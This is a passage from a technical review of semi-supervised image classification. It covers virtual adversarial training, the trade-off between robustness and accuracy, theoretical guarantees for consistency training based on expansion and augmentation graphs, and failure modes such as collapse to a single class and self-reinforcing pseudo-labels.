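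They then trained the same network on between 250 and 40,000 labelled images. As the training set grew, the test error fell and attacks along the manifold succeeded less often. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness along the manifold is essentially the same as generalisation. This is almost true by definition, since an adversarial example on the manifold is a natural input that the classifier gets wrong. The result for ordinary attacks is more informative. Their success rate hardly changed as accuracy improved, unless the network had undergone adversarial training.

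Training on adversarial examples from the manifold also lowered the test error, especially with few training images. The benefit was large for the artificial letters, smaller for handwritten characters and almost absent on FashionMNIST, where the generative models fit the data less well. Replacing the generative model with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar transformations restored the benefit, and worked better than choosing the same transformations at random. When suitable transformations are known, choosing them adversarially is probably a better way to smooth along the manifold than estimating a tangent space.

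### Does robustness cost accuracy?

VAT raises accuracy, but adversarial training for robustness usually lowers it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss can be unavoidable, and proved it for an artificial problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95 percent of the time, and each of $d$ other features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

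With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the correct label 99.9 percent of the time, because the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the mean of the weak features from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which reduces the accuracy of this classifier to 0.1 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error of $\delta$ on unperturbed inputs has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under this attack. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy on unperturbed inputs therefore has at most 19 percent accuracy under attack, no matter how much training data it has.

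Stutz and colleagues correctly object that the adversary in this problem can change the true label. In a typical perturbed example, the strong feature favours the original label by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour the opposite label by about 66 million to 1, so the best possible classifier should change its prediction. In real images, the perturbations are usually too small for a person to notice. The theorem therefore shows that a trade-off can exist, but does not show that there is one for photographs.

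Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of accuracy to limited data instead. They show that even correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse. Suppose that an output depends on three inputs, and that the true weights of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example reveals the third weight, and training picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first two to 0. Adding an example with inputs (1, 1, 0) and the correct output, 1, changes both to 0.5. This halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

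Unlabelled data help here because they show how much each input varies, and so which errors matter most. Robust self-training uses an ordinary classifier to pseudo-label the unlabelled examples, then trains a second model to predict these labels for both the original and the adversarially perturbed inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never increases the error on natural inputs for linear regression with noiseless outputs and unlimited unlabelled data.

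They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with all its labels and 500,000 additional unlabelled images. The adversary could change each colour value by up to 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the predictions for the original and perturbed images.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Accuracy on original images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
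| Ordinary | no | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | no | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust consistency loss | yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training | yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Without unlabelled images, accuracy was 7.9 percentage points lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training. With them, the gap was 4.6 points. Unlabelled data closed less than half of the gap in this experiment because ordinary training also improved.

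The robust consistency loss in the table is an extension of VAT that trains for stable predictions on the unlabelled images but doesn't use pseudo-labels for the unperturbed ones. It gave slightly lower accuracy than TRADES, which used no unlabelled images. But in a separate test, training on adversarially chosen rotations and shifts, which stay closer to the manifold, raised accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 percent, and robust self-training with the same transformations raised it to 95.8 percent.

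The two groups also report different effects of the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Both could be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical model by another group in which the drop first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero, provided the perturbations are small.

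### The cost in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, adversarially trained models were still less accurate than ordinary ones, and the cause was still in dispute. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, depending on the kind of attack, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. The few that beat their ordinary counterparts did so by at most 0.4 points. The newest of these models date from 2024, and about half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

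Stronger adversarial training worsens the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on original images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 comparison in which allowing larger perturbations late in training raised one method's accuracy under the strongest attack only from 50.72 to 50.91 percent, while its accuracy on original images fell from 82.09 to 77.57 percent.

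Recent work tries to reduce the loss of accuracy by choosing which images to perturb. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training images closest to the decision boundary, whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation. Weakening the perturbations on these images had almost no effect on robustness and could improve accuracy, whereas weakening them on the other images made the classifier much less robust. They also proved that, in a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes, enough unlabelled points can close the gap between the lower bounds on ordinary and robust error. This agrees with the limited-data explanation, but two bell-shaped classes are much simpler than photographs.

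In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2024) estimated tangent spaces with an auto-encoder and perturbed only the half of each training batch whose perturbations had the largest tangent components. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 81.53 to 83.47 percent on original images and from 35.89 to 36.58 percent under the strongest attack. Ordinary training reached 90.72 percent on original images, so the method recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

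Perturbing fewer images might alone explain that improvement. But Yi and colleagues also ran a comparison on artificial data with a known manifold, perturbing either the quarter of examples whose perturbations had the largest tangent parts or the quarter with the smallest. Perturbing the quarter with the largest gave higher accuracy in every setting, for example 93.5 percent against 87.9 percent. This is good evidence that the normal part of adversarial perturbations causes some of the loss of accuracy, though the auto-encoder's estimates for real photographs are much less certain.

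### Why does VAT improve accuracy?

The geometry is consistent with two explanations of why VAT works. Its perturbations may partly follow the data manifold, so that smoothing spreads labels from one natural image to another. Or they may mostly leave the manifold, in which case smoothing acts as a general regulariser that discourages needlessly complicated classifiers.

Yu and colleagues' results favour the manifold explanation, because the tangent part alone came closer to VAT on CIFAR-10 and beat it on FashionMNIST. Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments also favour it, because rotations and shifts raised accuracy while robustness to small pixel changes lowered it. But those networks had all the CIFAR-10 labels, and a general regulariser should help most when labels are scarce.

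The results on SVHN favour general regularisation, since the normal part alone did better than VAT. Random noise also supports it, because RPT achieved about half of VAT's improvement in the fully labelled comparisons, even though five sixths of the squared length of random noise on a CIFAR-10 image lies off the manifold if the manifold has 512 dimensions. The benefit that Tsipras and colleagues found with few training examples is further support.

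Measurements of adversarial directions are harder to interpret. Yi and colleagues found that label-based adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 made an average angle of 74 degrees with the estimated tangent space, so about 8 percent of their squared length lay along it. A random perturbation would have the same share if the tangent space had around 230 dimensions. The adversarial perturbations therefore lie along the manifold more than random ones do only if it has fewer dimensions than that, and nobody knows its exact dimension. These perturbations also came from an ordinary network, and a network trained with VAT may be sensitive to quite different directions.

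*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a reason to expect that a penalty on the squared gradient will flatten a classifier mainly off the data manifold. The squared gradient is the sum of a part tangent to the manifold and a part normal to it, and the penalty weights both equally. But the classifier has to change its prediction somewhere along the manifold to separate the classes, so flattening it there conflicts with fitting the labels. Flattening it off the manifold barely increases the labelled loss.

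They measured sensitivity along the data manifold and off it in CIFAR-10 networks trained with gradient penalties, random noise or adversarial perturbations. With little smoothing, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As smoothing increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still more smoothing, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. A classifier should therefore not be smooth in every direction along the data. Changing the background in a picture of a dog and changing the dog into a cat both move the image along the manifold, but only the second change should affect the prediction.

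If VAT follows the same pattern, both explanations may be right at different stages of training. Early on, the classifier is most sensitive off the manifold, so VAT's perturbations point there and smoothing acts as a general regulariser. As this sensitivity falls, the most sensitive direction turns towards the manifold, and VAT begins to link natural images. This is an inference from networks trained with all their labels. With only 4,000 labels, the labelled loss does less to keep the classifier from becoming flat along the manifold, so the turn might come later or not at all. Measuring the angle between VAT's perturbations and the tangent space throughout training would test this, preferably on artificial images whose manifold is known.

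## Can it be proved that local stability gives correct labels?

Local stability leads to correct labels if perturbations link most examples of each class to one another and rarely link different classes. Several groups have proved versions of this claim since 2019, under different assumptions about the links and the perturbations that create them.

### One label for each component

Xie and colleagues published a simple proof along with UDA. They treat every possible input as a node in a graph and join two nodes if augmentation can turn one into the other. A component is a set of nodes with paths between them and no links to the rest of the graph. If augmentation never changes a label, all the inputs in a component share a class, so one labelled example is enough to label the whole component. This is label propagation with links based on augmentations instead of distances.

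Augmenting only the labelled images spreads each label only to direct neighbours, whereas consistency training passes it on from neighbour to neighbour. Xie and colleagues illustrate the difference with a graph of 15 nodes. With strong augmentation, supervised training determines the labels of 9 nodes and consistency training determines all 15. Weak augmentation creates fewer links, so supervised training determines only 7 and consistency training 10.

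Let $P_i$ be the probability that a random example falls in component $i$. If none of $m$ random labelled examples falls there, the labels of that component remain unknown. The chance that a test example is in such a component is

$$\sum_i P_i\,(1 - P_i)^m.$$

With 40 labels and ten equal components, this chance is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5 percent. With 100 equal components, it is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67 percent, and about 460 labels are needed to bring it down to 1 percent. If the 100 components can have any sizes, about 3,700 labels are enough to reach 1 percent. More varied augmentations add links that merge components, so fewer labels are needed.

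The theorem has three assumptions: every augmented example could also occur as a natural input, augmentation never changes the label, and augmentation can always be reversed. Strong image augmentations violate the first and third. Covering a horse's head with a grey square produces a picture that would not occur naturally, and no operation on RandAugment's list can restore the head. The second assumption allows no exceptions, because if even one badly distorted picture could have come from either a horse or a deer, the horse and deer components merge and the theorem no longer applies.

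The proof also assumes that training spreads each label to every point in its component. It shows what a perfect learner could infer from the links, without analysing a network or a loss.

### Expansion and separation

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved a theorem that holds even when some links are wrong. Let $B(x)$ be the set of points within a small distance $r$ of some augmentation of $x$. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are neighbours if $B(x)$ and $B(x')$ overlap, which means that an augmentation followed by a small change can turn both into the same picture. The neighbourhood $N(V)$ of a set $V$ contains the neighbours of its members.

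Let $P_i$ now be the distribution of inputs in class $i$. It satisfies $(a, c)$-expansion if

$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\} \quad \text{for every set } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \le a.$$

With $c = 6$, any set that holds 2 percent of a class has a neighbourhood that holds at least 12 percent of it.

Expansion is a stronger requirement than having a single component, because it also rules out bottlenecks within the component. Suppose a tenth of all horse pictures show horses in stables, and only a few unusual pictures link them to the rest. The class is still one component, but the neighbourhood of the stable pictures is barely larger than the set itself. A classifier could label every horse in a stable as a deer and be inconsistent only on the few linking pictures.

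Separation requires that at most a share $\mu$ of inputs $x$ have a point in $B(x)$ whose true class differs from that of $x$.

The theorem starts from a pseudo-labeller $G_{\mathrm{pl}}$, a classifier that has learned from the labelled examples and makes some mistakes. A new classifier $G$ then minimises

$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\,L(G, G_{\mathrm{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G),$$

where $L$ is the share of inputs on which $G$ disagrees with the pseudo-labels. $R$ is a consistency loss, the share of inputs $x$ for which some point in $B(x)$ gets a different class from $x$. If expansion and separation hold, the error of the resulting classifier $\hat{G}$ satisfies

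$$\mathrm{Err}(\hat{G}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(G_{\mathrm{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

The pseudo-labels must be wrong for less than a third of each class. Sets no larger than the largest per-class error must expand by a factor of more than 3, and $c$ in the formula can't exceed 1 divided by that error.

Suppose that the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10 percent of each class, that $c = 6$ and that $\mu$ is 0.5 percent. The first term is 0.4 × 10 = 4 percent and the second is 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 percent, so the new classifier's error is at most 5.2 percent, about half that of the labels it learned from. With $c = 3$ the first term alone would be 10 percent, which is why the theorem requires $c$ to be greater than 3. If $c$ stays at 6 but $\mu$ rises above 2.5 percent, the bound exceeds the original 10 percent. Stronger augmentation therefore helps by enlarging neighbourhoods, but only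 as long as it seldom crosses class boundaries.

The proof relies on counting disagreements. With the same numbers, suppose that the new classifier is perfectly consistent and disagrees with the pseudo-labels on 10 percent of examples, as the true classifier would.

1. Let $V$ be the examples that both the pseudo-labels and the new classifier get wrong, and suppose they made up 3 percent of the data.
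2. By expansion, their neighbourhood within the same classes would contain at least 18 percent of the data. At most 10 percent has wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 8 percent would be neighbours with correct ones.
3. A consistent classifier gives neighbours the same class, so it would repeat its mistakes on these neighbours and disagree with their correct pseudo-labels.
4. It would also disagree with the wrong pseudo-labels outside $V$, on another 7 percent of the data. The total would be at least 15 percent, which contradicts the assumed 10 percent.

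To avoid the contradiction, $V$ must make up 2 percent or less. A similar count limits the mistakes on correctly pseudo-labelled examples to another 2 percent, and the two limits add up to the 4 percent in the bound.

Wei and colleagues also proved a version that uses no labels. The classifier minimises the consistency loss but has to predict every class reasonably often, which rules out putting everything in one class. If sets of up to half a class expand by a factor $c > 1$, the error is at most $\mu$ times the larger of 2 and $c/(c-1)$, provided $\mu$ is small compared with the rarest class. For $c = 1.5$ and $\mu$ = 0.5 percent, the bound is 1.5 percent. The classifier separates the classes without identifying which is which, but a few labels could supply their names.

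### Why training points need not be neighbours

Photographs in a training set differ so much that small changes almost never turn two of them into the same picture. Wei and colleagues show with a simple example that this doesn't rule out expansion, because expansion concerns all possible inputs, not just the training points.

Each class follows a bell curve in $d$ dimensions, with variance $1/d$ in every direction. Without augmentation, two points are neighbours if they are at most $1/\sqrt{d}$ apart, which is one standard deviation. For $d$ = 3,072, this distance is 0.018. Two random points from the same class are typically 1.41 apart, 78 times as far, so practically no two training points are neighbours.

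Yet the class as a whole expands. The points to the left of its centre make up half the class, and their neighbourhood, which reaches one standard deviation past the centre, contains 84 percent of it. For a bell curve, a half with a flat boundary grows the least, so every set of that size grows at least this much. Wei and colleagues state the result as an expansion factor of 1.5. If neighbourhoods are three times as wide, sets of up to 16 percent of the class grow about sixfold, which is enough for the theorem with pseudo-labels.

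The centres of two classes need to be only $\sqrt{\log d / d}$ apart, up to a constant factor, which is about 0.05 for $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions. Two points from the same class are much further apart than that, so grouping the training points by distance would fail. In a second example, each class lies on a curved surface, and the neighbourhood size depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the number of pixels.

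A network needs to be consistent between the training points as well as at them. Wei and colleagues proved that consistency at the training points is enough if the network has a large margin, meaning that its predictions don't change under small disturbances to every layer at once. The number of unlabelled examples needed can then grow as a power of the dimension, whereas in earlier proofs based on similar assumptions it grew exponentially. A large margin should also exclude the narrow spikes that Nadler and colleagues found in graph methods, because a network that changes its prediction within a tiny distance has a tiny margin there. But the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds a network with a large margin.

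### Worst-case and average stability

The consistency loss in this theorem is a worst-case loss, so an input counts as inconsistent if even one point in $B(x)$ gets a different class. VAT uses a gradient to approximate the search for such a point, while random noise tests one random point at a time.

In the Gaussian example, suppose a classifier wrongly cuts a class in half through its centre. $B(x)$ reaches half a standard deviation, and about 38 percent of the class lies within that distance of the cut, so the worst-case loss is about 38 percent. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation of the same length changes the prediction for only about 0.3 percent of the class. The loss under averaged noise is therefore very small even though the mistake affects half the class, and the theorem offers no guarantee for averaged noise.

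*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves related bounds for average stability. It studies a student model that learns from the predictions of a weaker teacher, which may mislabel some examples and leave others unlabelled. The student only has to give most points the same class as most of their neighbours, and may have adversarial examples around every input. But the data must satisfy robust expansion, which means that a neighbourhood stays large even after losing whichever small share of its links would shrink it most.

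This result suits augmentation better than random noise, because the neighbours in the average are other natural inputs, such as paraphrases of a review, and pixel noise doesn't produce them. Robust expansion also fails in the Gaussian example. Along any fixed direction, nearly all of a point's neighbours have almost the same coordinate as the point itself, so only a tiny share of the links produces the growth from 50 to 84 percent.

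### A bound on the number of labels

Wei and colleagues' theorem takes the quality of the pseudo-labels as given and doesn't state how many labels are needed to reach it. Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, bounds the expected error directly in terms of the number of labels $n_L$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}] \le \frac{C}{n_L} + R_{\mathrm{DA}}(y).$$

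The proof uses a graph whose nodes are the images in a fixed unlabelled sample. The weight of a link is the probability that augmentation produces the two images it joins from a common original. Training minimises the labelled loss plus a penalty on squared differences between the predictions for linked images, much as label propagation does. The term $R_{\mathrm{DA}}(y)$ is proportional to the normalised weight of links between images with different labels. It is essentially zero if augmentation never changes an image's class.

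If $C$ were 10 and $R_{\mathrm{DA}}$ were 0.02, the bound would be 6 percent with 250 labels and 2.25 percent with 4,000. Collecting more labels beyond 4,000 would lower the bound very little, while better augmentations could lower it a lot. The first term also shrinks faster than the usual supervised rate of $1/\sqrt{n_L}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many labels, compared with a hundred times at the usual rate.

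The fast rate comes from a stability argument. Removing one label and retraining changes the prediction for that example by at most a constant times $1/n_L$, so the model predicts a held-out label almost as well as one it trained on. Johnson and Zhang had already proved this rate for general graphs in 2007. Oberman applies it to a graph of augmentations, which makes the bound depend on the quality of the augmentations.

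The two main conditions for the fast rate are that the graph's components are of comparable size and that the gap between the scores that count as right and wrong does not shrink as the sample grows. If the sizes are not comparable, the rate falls back towards $\sqrt{q/n_L}$, where $q$ is the number of components. Even with balanced components, $C$ is proportional to $q$, so the bound is useful only if the labels clearly outnumber the components. The bound covers only the unlabelled images in the fixed sample, and Oberman leaves its extension to new images as an open problem.

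Oberman tested the theory on an artificial graph with 6,000 nodes in ten equal classes, varying the number of links between classes. The effect of removing a label fell exactly in proportion to $1/n_L$. When every node was labelled, the training loss rose in proportion to the weight of the links between classes, with a correlation of 0.99. But every prediction was still correct, so these links did not limit the accuracy achievable with enough labels.

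A tighter version of the bound, $\frac{C}{n_L}(1 + R_{\mathrm{DA}})$, fits this result better. In that version, wrong links increase the number of labels needed but leave no permanent error. The constant was also so large that the guaranteed loss far exceeded the measured loss, so the bound describes a trend but can't predict an error rate.

The experiment on CIFAR-10 provides little support for the theorem. Oberman used features from a network that had already trained on unlabelled images, and fitted a simple classifier to them with and without the graph penalty. Both versions reached the network's reported accuracy of 90.1 percent with about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels. Oberman explains that pretraining had already done the graph's smoothing, and uses the result only to describe how few labels such features need. The experiment did not measure the weight of the wrong links or the constants.

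### Why FixMatch may learn more features

These theorems describe which classifiers are consistent and accurate, but not how training finds them. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses gradient descent on a small three-layer convolutional network.

They assume that each class has two features, either of which is enough to recognise it. A car, for example, might have visible wheels and headlights. Most images show both features, but a few show only one. The analysis covers these steps:

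1. At first, few predictions pass FixMatch's confidence threshold, so the network learns mainly from the labelled images. It picks up one feature per class, say the wheels.
2. The wheels are enough to classify nearly all the labelled images, so their loss becomes small and gives the network little reason to learn the headlights. Supervised training ends here.
3. The network can now give confident and correct pseudo-labels to unlabelled cars that show both features.
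4. Strong augmentation hides the wheels in some of these images but keeps the pseudo-label "car". The network can reduce this loss only by learning to recognise the headlights.

Li and colleagues proved that FixMatch learns both features with high probability and classifies nearly all test images correctly. Supervised training does equally well on images that show both features but is right only about half the time on images that show only one. Li and colleagues assume that such images are rare, so their theory predicts only a small difference in overall error. The differences on real datasets are much larger. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, they measured 55.16 percent accuracy for FixMatch and 11.45 percent for supervised training. With so few labels, supervised training may not have learned even one feature of each class properly, and the theory doesn't cover that case.

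The theory also makes the simplifying assumptions that weak augmentation leaves an image unchanged and that strong augmentation removes at most one feature at a time. The second assumption fits Cutout, but not rotations or colour changes. The proof also requires many classes and far more unlabelled than labelled images.

One of its predictions is easy to test. If hiding learned features is what helps, covering the part of the image the network relies on most should work better than covering a random patch. Li and colleagues tested this with a variant called SA-FixMatch, which uses the network's gradients to find and cover that part. The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels.

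| Side of the covered square (pixels) | Random patch | Most important patch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.65 | 52.71 |
| 8 | 50.11 | 52.95 |
| 12 | 53.48 | 55.37 |
| 16 | 55.23 | 55.78 |

Choosing the patch helped most when the patch was small and a random one would often have missed the important features. On Imagewoof, a set of dog photographs in which the animal fills less of the picture, choosing the patch raised accuracy from 43.00 to 46.73 percent with 250 labels. These results support the proposed mechanism, but covering the most important part of an image also makes the image harder to classify, which might improve accuracy for other reasons.

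In another experiment, FixMatch was trained without additional images, reusing the labelled images as unlabelled ones. With 250 images from STL-10, its accuracy was 64.70 percent, compared with 44.06 percent for supervised training. Spreading labels to new images can't explain this gain. It could come from learning additional features, or from data augmentation alone, because the supervised network trained only on weakly augmented images.

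### Noise, adversarial perturbations and augmentation

The graph theorem gives the same result for random noise and for adversarial perturbations of the same maximum length, because it depends only on whether a link exists, not on how likely the link is. The two differ in Wei and colleagues' theorem, which gives no guarantee for averaged noise. Oberman's bound allows noise in principle, but short noise almost never turns one photograph into another, so nearly every image would be its own component and $C$ would be enormous.

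Adversarial perturbations fit Wei and colleagues' theorem best, because VAT approximates the consistency loss in the theorem. In their experiments, the network learned from labelled images in one dataset and pseudo-labelled images in another. Adding VAT raised accuracy on all six pairs of datasets, from 60.7 to 79.8 percent on one pair but only from 62.0 to 62.3 percent on another. Oberman's bound doesn't cover VAT, because the bound requires a graph that doesn't depend on the classifier, and VAT's perturbation directions change whenever the classifier does.

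All four results support augmentation, for different reasons. Augmentation merges components in the graph theorem, enlarges neighbourhoods in Wei and colleagues' theorem, adds links within classes in Oberman's bound and hides learned features in the analysis of FixMatch. Wei and colleagues' theorem does not exactly match UDA and FixMatch, which draw augmentations at random instead of searching for the worst one. But thousands of random draws per image over a long training run may come fairly close to the worst case, since an augmentation has only a few adjustable settings.

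The analysis of FixMatch also fits Cutout's advantage over small pixel changes. A network that recognises only wheels can satisfy the consistency loss as long as the wheels stay visible, which they do under small pixel changes, but Cutout can cover them. SA-FixMatch chooses the area to cover adversarially, by targeting the parts of the image that the network currently relies on.

### Measurements on images and text

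Expansion is hard to measure because it concerns every small set of possible inputs. Wei and colleagues used images from BigGAN, a network that generates artificial photographs, to search for neighbours outside the training set. A classifier with ten broad categories, such as dogs and boats, was wrong on 6.26 percent of these images. For 20 percent of the images they tested, the search found a very similar picture that the classifier got wrong. The set of mistakes therefore had a neighbourhood about 3.2 times its size, just above the factor of 3 that the theorem requires.

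This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the theorem requires every small set within each class to expand and the experiment tested only one set across all classes. The search may also have missed some neighbours, so the true factor for this set could be higher. With a factor of 3.2 and no links between classes, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most about 5.7 percent, only slightly below the original 6.26 percent. After training with pseudo-labels and VAT on 100,000 additional generated images, the measured error was 4.31 percent. The new classifier more often corrected mistakes that were close to a correctly labelled neighbour, as expected from the proof.

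Lang and colleagues tested their own version of expansion on IMDb film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative if it occurred less often. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained language model, and neighbours were paraphrases. The table shows errors, in percent, on the reviews that the rule labelled.

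| Reviews | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33 | 37 | 35 |

The bound correctly indicated that the student would improve on its teacher for negative reviews. It didn't guarantee an improvement for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the teacher. These expansion values compare shares of two different sets, so a value below 1 can still be useful, and the values aren't comparable with Wei and colleagues' factor. Lang and colleagues checked only the sets that repeated training runs produced, so they may have missed the set with the worst expansion.

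*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this result and traces expansion to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern that the weak model can use and one that only the strong model can learn, like the cars with both wheels and headlights in the analysis of FixMatch. Other researchers use Wei and colleagues' theorem to justify new methods. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) extends the theorem to cases where some mistakes matter more than others, and *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) applies it to rare classes.

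Research on contrastive learning has measured links between real photographs more directly. Contrastive learning is a form of pretraining that makes a network's features similar for two augmented copies of one image and different for copies of different images. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains how links can arise between different photographs, for instance when crops of two cars both show little more than a tyre. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), an earlier paper with the same approach, drew the graph for a sample of CIFAR-10 images at several crop strengths. With very weak crops, every link joined images of the same class, but there were few links and accuracy was 25 percent. With very strong crops, 87.6 percent of links joined different classes, close to the 90 percent expected by chance, and accuracy was 29 percent. Accuracy reached 75 percent at an intermediate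 strength.

But Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, found that the augmented copies of different photographs hardly overlap. They trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, all from the same class, an augmented copy came from. The network was right on more than 99.5 percent of new copies, even with the full set of crops, flips, colour changes and blurring. If each of the 50,000 training images is its own component, the graph theorem with 4,000 labels leaves the labels of 92 percent of test examples undetermined, whereas FixMatch's error with that many labels was 4.26 percent.

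The measurement is consistent with the theorem of Wei and colleagues, which needs links among all possible images but not among the training images alone. However, it means that links between training images can't explain why consistency training works, and that much of the connection must come from the network. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by adding to each image a few pixels that identified it uniquely, so that no two images could share an augmented copy. After contrastive learning, a convolutional network still classified the images well, while two other kinds of network did little better than guessing.

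## When does enforcing stability make a classifier worse?

The theorems in the previous section assume that most pseudo-labels are right, that perturbations seldom cross class boundaries and that the unlabelled examples belong to the labelled classes. When one of these assumptions fails, a consistency loss can make a classifier stable but wrong. The loss can also be low for a classifier that has learned nothing.

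### The same answer for every input

The constant classifier described earlier has zero consistency loss. The labelled loss penalises it, but acts directly only on the labelled images. A flexible network could therefore fit 40 labelled images and classify nearly every other image as a deer, changing its prediction only close to each labelled image, like the spikes in graph methods.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe a milder version of this problem. Early in training, when most predictions are wrong, a network that learns from its own pseudo-labels tends to put every image in one class. They discourage this with the penalty

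$$R_A = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{\bar{h}_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the expected share of class $c$ and $\bar{h}_c$ is the average probability that the network gives this class across a batch of images. With two equally common classes, the penalty is zero if the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.51 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. It grows without limit as one class disappears.

The labelled loss also needs enough weight. With 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images and random batches of 100, each batch contains only one labelled image on average, so Arazo and colleagues put a minimum number of labelled images in every batch. They preferred this to giving the labelled loss a larger weight because it makes frequent small corrections rather than rare large ones.

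It is unclear whether a very large unlabelled set can outweigh the labels in practice. Oliver and colleagues added up to 531,131 unlabelled digits to SVHN with 1,000 labels. Performance levelled off at about 80,000 unlabelled images, and the Π-model seemed to get slightly worse beyond that. But Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, found that 500,000 extra images cut the Π-model's error from 6.83 to 3.26 percent with 500 labels. Tuning may explain the disagreement, because Oliver and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the standard task.

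### Stable but undecided

A classifier can also lower its consistency loss by becoming less confident. In the earlier one-dimensional example, $f$ rose from 0 to 1 and the penalty was 0.377. If $f$ rises only from 0.45 to 0.55 along a curve of the same shape, its slope is a tenth as steep everywhere and the penalty is a hundredth as large. The boundary stays at 0.776, so the predicted classes don't change. But a small error in $f$ can now push many predictions to the wrong side of 0.5.

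Entropy minimisation counters this by penalising the entropy of each prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. The penalty is 0.693 for a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.056 for (0.99, 0.01). When Miyato and colleagues added it to VAT, the error fell by 7 percent on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels (from 14.18 to 13.15 percent) and by 26 percent on SVHN with 1,000 labels (from 5.77 to 4.28 percent). Oliver and colleagues found a reduction of only about 5 percent on each dataset. Their error on SVHN fell from 5.63 to 5.35 percent, a drop hardly larger than the variation between runs, so the large gain Miyato and colleagues found on SVHN may depend on the network or its settings.

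Entropy minimisation does not work well alone. Oliver and colleagues tried it on two interlocking half-moons of points, where the ideal boundary runs through the gap. The network instead learned a boundary that cut through the unlabelled points, and made its predictions extremely confident everywhere by enlarging its raw scores. A boundary that winds between individual points incurs almost no entropy penalty if the predictions change steeply enough. VAT penalises such a boundary because a perturbation can move a nearby point across it. Together, the two penalties push the classifier to predict confidently at each point and to keep that prediction for some distance around it.

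Sharpened targets have a similar effect to the entropy penalty, while a confidence threshold excludes each image until the model's confidence in its prediction reaches the threshold. A threshold is not enough by itself either. Oliver and colleagues tested pseudo-labelling with the same threshold as FixMatch, 0.95, but without a consistency loss. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 17.78 percent, lower than that of training on the labelled images alone but higher than the Π-model's.

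### Mistakes that reinforce themselves

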